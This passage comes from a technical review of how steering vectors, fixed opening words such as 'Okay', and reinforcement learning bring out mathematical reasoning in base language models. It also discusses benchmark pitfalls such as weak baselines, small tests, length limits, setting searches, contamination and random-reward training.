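The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tried "To" as the opening word on the same Qwen model, with a plain-text prompt and a lower temperature. The model solved 63.3% of MATH-500 without "To", and adding it raised this by only two to three percentage points. In Sinii and colleagues' chat format, the model solved 37.7% without "To". Much of the gain from "To" on this model may therefore come from repairing a bad start caused by the chat format and high temperature.

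### What the word "To" leaves unexplained

In Qwen, the best single vector scores about 15 points higher than starting the answer with "To" when answers are sampled, and about nine points higher when the model always picks the most likely token. Vectors at the earlier layers must therefore do more than supply that word. By the end of the network, their effects resembled one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the last-layer vector was only about 0.21.

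Sinii and colleagues traced the second-to-last layer's vector in more detail because only one layer comes after it. Adding the vector after that final layer worked about as well as using the last-layer vector. Adding it inside the final layer, between the attention step and the token-by-token step, kept more than half of its full gain. The rest of the gain came through a single attention head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel.

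Even in that head, the vector did not change which tokens the model attended to. Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Adding the same s to every item in the average gives

a₁(x₁ + s) + a₂(x₂ + s) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + s

so the result moves by s whatever the weights are. This means that the vector could just as well enter after the attention step, and a vector trained at that point reached 38.8%. Its effect then passes through the token-by-token transformation, which can turn the same constant into different changes at different tokens. In the examples, the vector favoured "To" at the start, but later it also favoured "calculations" over "solution", as well as line breaks and the markers that begin comments in Python code.

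These later changes might improve the reasoning, or they might be side effects. Sinii and colleagues don't report a run that starts the answer with "To" and applies the vector only after that word, so the gain from the later changes is unknown.

In Llama, the opening word explains less of the gain. The last-layer vector gives about a fifth of the gain from full training and mainly raises "Step" at the first position. The second-to-last vector's gain comes partly through attention, but no single attention head accounts for that part. Adding "Step" as text also helped, and it did better than the vector when the model always picked the most likely token. In that setting, however, the vector scored only 21.6%, against 21.5% for the unedited model. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps, since it is still applied after the first token.

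They also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave Qwen2.5-7B 74% of the gain from its own, but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by a point. Vectors from the Llama base model raised the instruct model's score from 3.3% to 17.0% when both models used the same prompt format. With a different chat format, its score went from 11.8% to 11.7%. At least in this case, the vectors depended on the prompt format more than one would expect of a general direction for mathematical reasoning.

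### Finding an opening that works for every problem

Wang, Dravid and their co-authors searched for opening cues directly, without training a vector and without an answer key. For each base model and prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 100 training problems from MATH, rank openings of up to two tokens by the average probability that the model gives them, and keep the top 20.
2. Have the model write 16 answers after each opening to each of 30 training problems.
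3. Drop any opening that leaves many more answers without a final result than the model does on its own.
4. Choose the opening whose final answers agree most.

The researchers measured agreement by the entropy of the 16 final answers in bits, which is 0 if all agree and 1 if they split evenly between two. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen cue lowered the average entropy from 1.46 to 0.44. Samples can agree on a wrong answer, so they checked the method by scoring 500 openings on MATH-500. The chosen cue scored within 1.1 points of the best.

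The cue is a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen3-14B's base model. Each model gets the same cue for every problem on every test.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | RL-trained | Qwen3-14B | With cue | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
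| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

Starting the answer with a two-token cue raises Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the RL-trained version. On harder problems, the cue gives a smaller share of the RL-trained model's gain, about 81% on AMC, 60% on AIME 2025 and 49% on AIME 2024. For Qwen3-14B, the cue matches reinforcement learning even on AIME. But the RL-trained Qwen model comes from the researchers' own 300-step run, which limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while the Allen Institute released the RL-trained Olmo model. A longer or stronger training run might outperform the cue in Qwen as well.

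Part of Olmo's gain comes from avoiding very poor openings. The prompt ends with an instruction about where to put the answer, without a full stop, and the base model usually completes that sentence first. In 56% of its answers, it then starts a new line without leaving a blank one. Its most common next words are "Answer", which leads to a correct result 14% of the time, and "Problem", which does so 1% of the time. When it leaves a blank line instead, it is right 72% of the time. Even without help, it begins 28% of its answers with the full cue, so the ability was already visible.

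Better prompts did not remove the difference. With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and then opens a solution, Olmo-3-7B scored 35.2% without a cue and 73.6% with one. After four worked examples, the scores were 38.8% and 67.5%. The researchers also ran GEPA, a program in which another language model proposes openings and learns from graded answers. The opening it selected, "Let's analyze the problem carefully", gave 67.0%. This opening describes the task sensibly but did worse than "Okay", although this was a single run.

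### What reinforcement learning does to the opening

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the same openings more common. In the researchers' runs, it raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and the probability of Qwen3-14B's cue from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and RL-trained models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens, and the average difference was small after that.

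Wang and colleagues tested how much the opening matters by having one Olmo model begin each MATH-500 answer and another finish it. They switched models two tokens after the first blank line.

| Who begins | Who finishes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |

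The third row is strong evidence that the base model can carry out the rest of the solution. The second row is harder to interpret because a base model that jumps to an answer may finish it before the first blank line, which leaves the RL-trained model little to improve.

A similar experiment in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) used a simplified RL-trained model that keeps only the strongest single component of the weight changes. When a base model continued from the first 20 tokens of this model's answers, its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. But 20 tokens are about a sentence, and a sentence written for a particular problem, unlike a fixed cue, can include the first step of its solution.

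The prompt can also hide what training has changed. An RL-trained version of the larger Olmo-3-32B solved 89.7% of MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training. With the other prompt it solved 54.3%, only eight points more than the base model. Adding a cue to the other prompt raised the RL-trained model to 92.4% and the base model to 91.5%. In this case, reinforcement learning had mostly trained the model to open its answers well when given one particular prompt.

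These results conflict less than they seem to with the token-swapping experiments, where hundreds of later replacements mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences over many answers at each position, so disagreements that fall at different places in different answers would hardly show. The swapping experiments also used AIME problems, on which the cue gave Olmo-3-7B only half or somewhat more of the gain. A good start seems to be enough for most of MATH-500, but later choices matter more on longer problems.

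### Longer answers, and cues that come too late

Opening with "Okay" lengthens Olmo-3-7B's average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so some of the improvement might come from writing more. To test this, Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at various lengths and graded what was left. Accuracy was higher with the cue at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, and it reached the RL-trained model's accuracy at about half the limit. Some other openings produced answers twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the model without a cue.

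Which tokens open the answer matters too. Five pairs of random tokens scored between 27% and 42%. The blank line alone scored 76.6%, because the model nearly always writes "Okay" after it. "Okay" without the blank line scored 74.9%. "To" after a blank line scored 56.7% and led to shorter, textbook-style answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 97% of the answers after "Okay" and in 5% of those after "To".

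The researchers also inserted "Okay" at the start of later paragraphs. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when the cue came at the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% when it came at the third to sixth, compared with 38% without a cue. Similarly, the single-feature edit by He and colleagues lost nearly all its effect when they delayed it by a few tokens.

Hidden states may help explain why timing matters. Wang and colleagues compared the states at layer 24 with 48,496 stored states from training documents, and measured what share of the ten most similar ones came from written-out reasoning. "Okay" raised this share wherever it appeared. The share was still 21 percentage points higher after 256 tokens when "Okay" opened the second paragraph, but the increase had nearly disappeared after 16 tokens when it opened the fourth. The text the model has already written apparently weakens the effect of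 a late cue. This comparison measures similarity, so it cannot show that the states cause the better answers.

### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

The meaning of "Okay" doesn't explain a gain of 36 points on MATH-500, so Wang and colleagues suspected the training data, which Olmo's developers have published. After the main pretraining, Olmo goes through *mid-training*, a shorter stage on selected documents in which it still only learns to predict text. These documents include reasoning texts from other language models, including the thinking model QwQ, and 83% of these texts begin with "Okay".

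To test whether this pairing creates the cue, the researchers took the model from before mid-training and trained it on three versions of ten billion tokens from the same selection. The first version left the text unchanged. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large set of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 when each word follows a full stop and a blank line.

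| Opening | Unchanged text | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also made to introduce questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| "Alright" | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

With the unchanged text, a model that has to start with "Chicken" invents a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it writes "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solves the problem it was given. In other sentences it still treats a chicken as a bird. In the third version, "Okay" makes the model write a new question instead of an answer, and accuracy falls to almost zero, while the other words still work. Because the experiment changes the data, it shows cause and effect, which a correlation between cues and documents could not. The researchers found the same pattern with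 "Alright" and "duck", and in a second model, SmolLM3-3B.

Training on all 100 billion tokens gave the same result at a higher level. With "Chicken", the figure was 76.9% for the model trained on the replaced text and 18.2% for the model trained on the original.

Instructions can acquire their effect in the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the ten billion tokens. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then gave 16.5% on MATH-500, up from 6.4%, and "Think step by step" gave 14.9%. These scores are low, but a phrase unrelated to reasoning worked at least as well as "step by step". This supports Ma and colleagues' worry that a feature that triggers reasoning may represent only a cue.

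A cue's effect also depends on what comes before it. After the edit that made "Okay" introduce questions, SmolLM3 scored 2.4% when the word followed a blank line and 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens a thinking model's reasoning. The edit had changed the word's effect after a blank line but not after the marker.

### When the base model has already read reasoning

Olmo-3-7B is usually classed as a base model, but some of its training text came from thinking models, which is a form of distillation. If an edit or a cue brings out long, self-correcting reasoning, the model may be imitating another model's style that its developers trained into it shortly before release, rather than drawing on what it learned from ordinary books and web pages.

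It is less certain how much of the ability came from these texts. The reasoning cue already helped Olmo at the end of pretraining, before mid-training. "Hmm" works nearly as well as "Okay", although it opens only 13 of the 148,607 reasoning texts in the ten billion tokens. People write "okay" and "hmm" when they think aloud, so ordinary text could have taught the model part of the association. That would also explain why "Okay" kept its effect after the researchers removed it from mid-training.

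But the reasoning texts used later in training seem to add some skill as well as a cue. In SmolLM3, increasing their share from 0.55% to 10% of the training tokens raised accuracy after "Okay" from 19.3% to 25.1%, with the same total amount of training. For Olmo, accuracy after "Okay" was 31.9% after ten billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after 100 billion. The reasoning texts can't account for all of that rise, because the mid-training data also contains much other mathematics, and the shorter run stopped before the learning rate had fallen.

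In Olmo, reinforcement learning may be bringing out abilities that came from an earlier round of distillation, which complicates the claim that it only brings out what pretraining supplied. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of Qwen3, because its developers have not published its training data. Without such a check, experiments on recent base models cannot show that reasoning emerges from ordinary text alone.

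Llama-3.1-8B is a useful contrast because Meta released it in July 2024, before the first widely used thinking models. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for it. With their usual prompt, 94% of its answers contained no result that the grading program could find, and the best opening they report gave 2.0% accuracy on MATH-500. Four worked examples raised accuracy to 18.7%, and adding any of the tested cues to the examples lowered it. The lack of reasoning texts in its training might explain this, but the model is also weaker at mathematics in general.

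### What this means for internal edits

Opening cues strengthen the case that the ability is already in the weights. Choosing one of 20 openings takes about 4.3 bits of information, far less than any steering vector can hold, and the choice is the same for every problem, so the cue cannot supply the solutions. The samples used to choose it came from the base model itself, and no answer key or thinking model guided the choice. For Olmo on MATH-500, the cue raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts only from 94.0% to 95.4%. It mainly made solutions that the model already produced more frequent. Qwen3-14B gained more on AIME 2024, from 37.9% to 61.5% under the same measure, so a cue can also lead to solutions that ordinary sampling seldom reaches.

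The same results weaken the case for editing hidden states. If two tokens of text produce the same gain as an edit, the edit was unnecessary, and reasoning directions may not be needed to explain the gain. He and colleagues' edit made "Let" the most likely first word, but they did not report the effect of starting the answer with "Let" without the edit. Venhoff and colleagues attribute their gains to steering the base model into the right kind of step at the right time. Some of that effect may come from the first sentence, and a run with a fixed opening and the same prompt would show how much. The opening has to suit the model, since "To" does little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a suitable prompt and "Okay" lowers its score.

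The Llama base model gives the best evidence that an internal edit can do more than an answer's opening words. In the transfer experiments, vectors trained by reward at all layers raised its MATH-500 score from 1.9% to 26.1%, while none of the tested opening cues raised it above 2.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt achieved most of that gain, bringing the model to 18.7%. The remaining gap of about seven points is a rough figure because the two groups used different prompts and temperatures, and the vectors were trained with an answer key.

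## How to read a benchmark gain from an edit

That seven-point estimate compares scores from two research groups, and different groups' scores for the same unedited model can differ by far more than seven points. Sinii and colleagues report in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* that unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 1.5% of MATH-500, while Zhao and colleagues report 15.6% and Venhoff and colleagues report 39.1%. On GSM8K, Sinii's group got 0.6% and Venhoff's group got 51.9%. From a baseline of 1.5%, an edit can produce a very large gain without bringing out any mathematical ability. Scores can also rise through luck, a change in answer length, a search over many settings, or test problems that the model saw in training.

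### The starting score

A model earns credit for a problem only if it solves the problem and gives the answer in a form that the grader accepts. If s is the share of problems it solves, and f is the share of those solutions that the grader accepts, then

score = s · f

The setups affected both factors. Sinii and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, gave credit only for correct answers in a box, and averaged eight attempts. Venhoff and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer format, always took the most likely token, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Its grades agreed closely with human grades. If the model solved 39.1% of the problems in both setups, Sinii and colleagues' stricter grading accepted only about 4% of its solutions. Accepting them all would add 37.6 points to the score without the model solving any more problems. But some of the difference must come from the temperature,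 because random sampling also makes a small model worse at mathematics.

The model scored lower on GSM8K than on MATH-500 in the strict setup, although GSM8K is much easier, which suggests that format matters. Published solutions to MATH problems put the answer in a box, unlike those for GSM8K, so MATH problems may prompt the model to box its answer.

A strict grader does not easily explain the 15.6% that Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because they report 69.2% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 63.9% that Venhoff's group found. In Zhao's setup, the score jumps from 27.8% at three billion parameters to 69.2% at seven billion, so the smaller models were probably failing at something besides mathematics, such as ending an answer properly. Zhao's edit raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 15.6% to 18.6%, which is still less than half the score that Venhoff's group measured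 without an edit.

The next table takes the scores that Sinii's reward-trained vectors reached and measures the gain from each starting score.

| Base model and test | Unedited (Sinii) | With vectors | Gain in points | Unedited (Venhoff) | Gain from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 49.9 | 39.1% | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 73.2 | 51.9% | 21.9 |
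| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 28.7% | 65.3% | 36.5 | 66.5% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 50.6 | 74.0% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.8% | 22.1% | 21.3 | 32.3% | −10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 69.3 | 45.6% | 24.8 |

About a quarter of Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 gain and 30% of its GSM8K gain remain when measured against the higher baseline. For the other two models, none of the MATH-500 gain remains. This comparison somewhat understates the vectors' effect, because the edited models would also score higher with greedy decoding and a lenient grader, though probably by less. When Sinii's group switched Qwen2.5-Math-7B from temperature 1 to greedy decoding in a later experiment, the untrained model gained 10.5 points and the fully trained one only 2.2. The original comparison therefore cannot separate better mathematics from gains that greedy decoding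 and a lenient grader would also produce, and its negative numbers don't show that the vectors did harm.

The Llama row also weakens the argument that vectors can do more than an answer's opening words can. That argument relied on a MATH-500 score of 26.1% with vectors, but the same model scores 32.3% without them when given a plain prompt, greedy decoding and a lenient grader. The vectors may therefore have added no mathematical ability.

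A low starting score can also inflate the share of the gap recovered. In Venhoff's setup, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of GSM8K while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.5%, so the prompt probably held the larger model back. The guided version of the 32B model scored 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so the edits recovered 94% of the gap. If a better prompt had raised the unedited model to 90% and the guided score had stayed the same, the edits would still have recovered 76% of the gap, but with a gain of 5.5 points instead of 26.

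### Small tests

When two versions of a model take the same test, only the problems on which they differ tell us which version is better. If an edit makes no real difference, each of these problems is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Suppose the versions differ on n problems and the edited model loses l of them, fewer than half. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

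p = 2 · [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, l)] / 2ⁿ

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Researchers usually ask for p below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

On AIME 2024, the GLoRE method of Tang and colleagues raised an instruct model from four correct answers to eight out of 30. The totals don't show how many problems the model solved before the edit but missed after it. In the best case there were none, so n is 4 and p is 2/16, or 0.125. Zhao's edit raised Qwen2.5-7B from 18 to 23 of the 40 AMC problems, for which the best case is 2/32, or 0.0625. Even in the best case, neither gain reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, and p would be higher if the edited model missed any problem it had solved before.

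| Result | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRE on AIME 2024, 4 to 8 correct | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Zhao's edit on AMC 2023, 18 to 23 correct | 0 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| | 1 | 6 | 0.125 |
| Zhao's edit on MATH-500, 346 to 360 correct | 0 | 14 | 0.0001 |
| | 15 | 29 | 0.049 |
| | 16 | 30 | 0.054 |
| | 35 | 49 | 0.16 |

On MATH-500, the 2.8-point gain passes the threshold if the edited model lost no more than 15 problems that the unedited model had solved. The ablations suggest that the true number could be near that limit. Forcing the word "wait" without amplifying any neurons lowered the score from 346 to 330, so it must have turned at least 16 correct answers into wrong ones. The full method also forces "wait", although the amplification may have corrected some of those answers. A list of which problems each version solved would show how many the full method lost.

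Consistency across models can make up for weak individual results. Across five Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Zhao's edit raised the score in 12 of 13 comparisons and tied in the other. If those comparisons were independent, 12 rises and no falls would give a p-value of 0.0005. But the models all belong to one family and were tested on the same problems, and the researchers may have chosen settings that suited those problems. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

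An AIME exam with one attempt at each of its 30 problems is almost useless for comparing edits. Even if the edited model still solves every problem it solved before, it must solve six more to get a p-value below 0.05, which is a rise of 20 points. Repeated attempts reduce the sampling error. For a model that scores 20%, the standard error due to sampling is up to 7.3 points with one attempt per problem, and up to 1.8 with 16. However, the 30 problems may still happen to suit one method, no matter how many attempts are made.

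Published error bars sometimes leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Venhoff and colleagues report that unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 39.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They decoded greedily, which normally gives the same answer each time, and ran the grader three times, so the 0.1 reflects only inconsistency in the grading. A different choice of 500 problems would move the score by about two points. This matters most when the gap between the base model and the thinking model is small. For their smallest pair, the edits recovered 8.9 of the 9.3 points between the two models on MATH-500, or 95%. If the true gap were two points wider or narrower, the same gain would be 79% or 122% of it. On 1,000 other problems from MATH, the edits recovered 107% of the gap, which means that the edited model scored slightly above the thinking model.

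### Answers cut off by a length limit

Evaluation programs stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. A model that is still working when it reaches the limit has usually given no final answer, so it gets no credit. If two methods write answers of different lengths, the limit can change which one scores higher.

This probably happened on GPQA in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), another version of their study of single features. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged 510 tokens per answer, with a standard deviation of only 12. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 508 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 495. Answers to 198 different science questions would not naturally be so similar in length, so there was probably a limit of 512 tokens, a common setting.

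If that was the limit, most answers ran almost to it. Qwen3-4B's answers fell short by two tokens on average, so at most 2/32 of them, or about 6%, can have been 32 or more tokens short. The Llama model's answers fell short by 17 tokens on average, so at most 17% of them can have been 100 or more tokens short.

The scores fit this explanation. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 18.8% and the Llama model 19.7%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the direct prompt, they scored 32.8% and 41.9%. If the Llama model's finished answers were as accurate as its direct ones, its score of 19.7% would mean that 53% of its answers received no credit because they were unfinished.

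Two further results support it. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 reasoning features in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell sharply on GSM8K but rose from 18.8% to 21.7% on GPQA, while the average answer length fell from 510 tokens to 476. Shorter answers would let a few more of them finish before being cut off, whereas damaging a model's reasoning should not help it with graduate-level science. In the distilled thinking model, whose answers ran far past 512 tokens, the reasoning prompt did better on GPQA than the direct prompt.

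The 512-token limit may also have made the edit look better on GSM8K by lowering the reasoning prompt's score. For Qwen3-4B, the edited direct prompt scored 60.0% with an average of 141 tokens per answer, and the reasoning prompt scored 61.1% with an average of 421 tokens (standard deviation 101). If the same limit applied, it cut off many of the longer answers, and the reasoning prompt's true lead could be much larger than one point. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reasoning answers averaged only 234 tokens, so the reasoning prompt's six-point lead is more trustworthy.

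An edit that makes a model write three times as much also uses three times as much computation, so a comparison can be unfair even with a longer limit. Wang and colleagues dealt with both problems in their study of opening cues by grading all answers at several cut-off points. Readers can then see whether a method improves the model's reasoning or only makes it write more.

### The best of many settings

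Researchers who use a steering vector have to choose a layer, a strength and a sign. Trying 28 layers, ten strengths and both signs gives 560 combinations. Even if none of them is useful, one will have the highest score.

Suppose each useless setting changes the model's wording enough to alter the result on 40 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 problems. The best of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is 14 problems, or 2.8 points, the same as Zhao's gain on this test. On a 30-problem AIME exam where each setting alters six results, the best of 20 settings would gain between four and five problems on average. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar results, so 560 combinations behave like far fewer independent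 tries, but picking the best one still inflates the measured gain.

This calculation does not show that Zhao's gain arose this way, but the researchers did use test problems while designing the method. In a preliminary experiment, they amplified 200 neurons by three constant factors and plotted accuracy on the MATH test set, from which MATH-500 comes. The final method involved further choices, such as the number of neurons and the five-digit rule.

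Tang and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much choosing the best setting inflated their gain. They tried GLoRE's two vectors at the first and last tokens in all four combinations, which scored 74.4%, 76.2%, 75.8% and 75.0% on MATH-500, and kept the best. If the four combinations are actually equivalent, their average of 75.4% is a better estimate, and the gain over the step-by-step prompt is about 2.6 points instead of 3.4. They did not always choose the highest score, though. Their main result uses the ordinary version of GLoRE, even though a variant that retrieved states from long solutions scored 76.4% on MATH-500 and 37.9% on GPQA.

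Selection matters much less for large effects. Ten random features gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an average of 26.1% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The expected best of ten is about 31%, far below the 73.3% from the chosen feature, so a lucky search does not explain the rise, whatever that feature represents.

Researchers usually guard against this by making every choice on a separate set of problems and then running the test once. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of category vectors for each pair of models, compared them on 788 questions outside the benchmarks, and used only the best set for the reported scores. The separate problems should not include the test questions or reworded versions of them. They should also exclude problems used to build the vector or choose the feature, because an edit may work unusually well on those. If researchers revise the method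 after seeing the test scores, the separate problems no longer protect the result, because the test has then helped choose the method. If they claim that an edit improves reasoning in general, the test should include a kind of task that they didn't use to make any choice.

Another check is to compare the edit with random vectors of the same length. When Venhoff's group replaced the trained category vectors this way, the average gap recovered on MATH-500 and GSM8K fell from about 77% to −28% for one pair of models and −13% for another. Pushing hidden states by that amount in a random direction clearly doesn't help. But a small network had learned how strongly to apply the trained vectors, and the random ones weren't tuned in this way. To test whether a gain comes from picking the best of many tries, researchers would give random vectors the same number of tries and compare the best of them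 with the best trained vector.

The trained vectors still recovered 20% and 28% of the gap when the category was chosen at random. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the 32-billion-parameter pair but −8% for the smaller one. Roughly a quarter to a third of the full effect therefore comes from adding a trained vector of any category, and the rest depends on matching the vector to the step.

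### Problems the model has already seen

If a test problem was in a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*, the model can answer it from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a test for this. Researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model must have seen many of these problems, but the test doesn't show whether it also remembers their answers.

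Suppose a model has seen 54.6% of the problems with their solutions, and an edit makes it recall the right answer on 90% of those instead of 60%. The total score rises by 0.546 × 30, or 16.4 points, even if the model does no better on the unseen problems. An edit could have this effect by making the model begin its answer like a published solution. Nobody has shown that an edit works this way, but a gain on MATH-500 alone cannot rule it out for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

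Suspicion grew when Shao and colleagues found that training could help even with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, an exam written after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, most of the gain disappeared.

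Random rewards recovered 74% of the gain from real rewards, which is as much as many edits achieve. Part of that gain may come from fixing the format, since Liu and colleagues found an 18.4-point difference between a step-by-step chat format and the bare question on the same model and test. Either way, a gain of this size is not evidence that a method has found anything related to correct reasoning.

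*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination is the main cause. It repeats the experiment on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed its earlier best-of-16 score. With random or incorrect rewards, training became unstable, and rewarding wrong answers while penalising right ones made performance collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass its best-of-16 score even with correct rewards.

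Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping is another cause. Their training method clips each update, which limits how far it can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. Random rises and falls should cancel out on average, but clipping removes more of the rises for unlikely tokens. This may strengthen the model's existing habits, such as the tendency of Qwen models to reason in the style of computer code.

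Others reply that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can gain too. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The paper also notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar. Its researchers therefore trained on datasets that the Qwen developers do not list among their sources. This avoids training on familiar problems, but the model may still have seen the test problems before.

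### Random rewards on problems nobody had seen

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that contamination explains everything. It used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked, but random rewards still had little effect. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

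One experiment compared a version of the model from the end of pretraining with one from five billion tokens into mid-training, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trained on. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per condition. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The later version's larger gains must therefore come from something it picked up during those five billion tokens.

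These runs also show how misleading the best result can be. The later version started at 13.5%, and one of its 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. This variation between runs could help explain why the RandomCalculation experiment found no reliable gain from random rewards, although the two studies also used different models and problems.

In another experiment, the questions were also strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The questions and rewards contained no information about arithmetic, so the training must have made the model use ability it already had. Mao and colleagues use *reachability* to mean the level a model can attain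 under fixed limits on training and information, and they propose using random rewards to measure unused ability.

This supports the idea that the model has hidden ability, but it weakens the case for any particular edit. If random updates can bring out a skill, a steering vector that brings out the same skill need not point in a special direction. Testing on fresh problems rules out only the recall of particular answers. It doesn't show that the model learned this type of problem from ordinary text. In OLMo-2, the large gains appeared only after training on selected documents had begun.

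Edits show a similar difference between model families. The input vectors that Kang, Shi and Chen fitted without using correct answers helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both differences could reflect strong habits or memorised problems that are more common in Qwen models than in Llama models. If a method is tested only on Qwen, its gains may therefore reflect how those models were trained.

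### Controls that separate the explanations

The seven controls below test these explanations against each other. A comparison is fair only if researchers tune the alternative as much as the edit. If they try 50 settings for a vector, they should also try 50 prompts or 50 random vectors on the same tuning problems.

| Control | How to run it | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | Search for the prompt, answer format and temperature that suit the unedited model | The edit only repaired a poor setup or replaced a missing instruction |
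| Opening cue | Fix the first one or two tokens and leave the hidden states alone | The edit works only by changing how the answer begins |
| Random vector of equal size | Add many random vectors at the same layer, with the same search over strengths and signs | Any push of that size would help, or the search found a lucky setting |
| Equal token budget | Grade both versions at several length limits | The gain comes from writing more, or from finishing before the limit |
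| Fresh problems | Use problems written or generated after the model's training data was collected | The model recalls test problems or their answers |
| Several model families | Include base models from different developers, preferably some with published training data | The gain depends on one family's training data or habits |
| pass@k curve | Sample both versions up to a large k | If the curves meet, the edit added few solutions that the base model could not already reach; if the edited curve stays higher, it may have supplied something new |

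## Tests in which the hidden ability, or its absence, is known in advance

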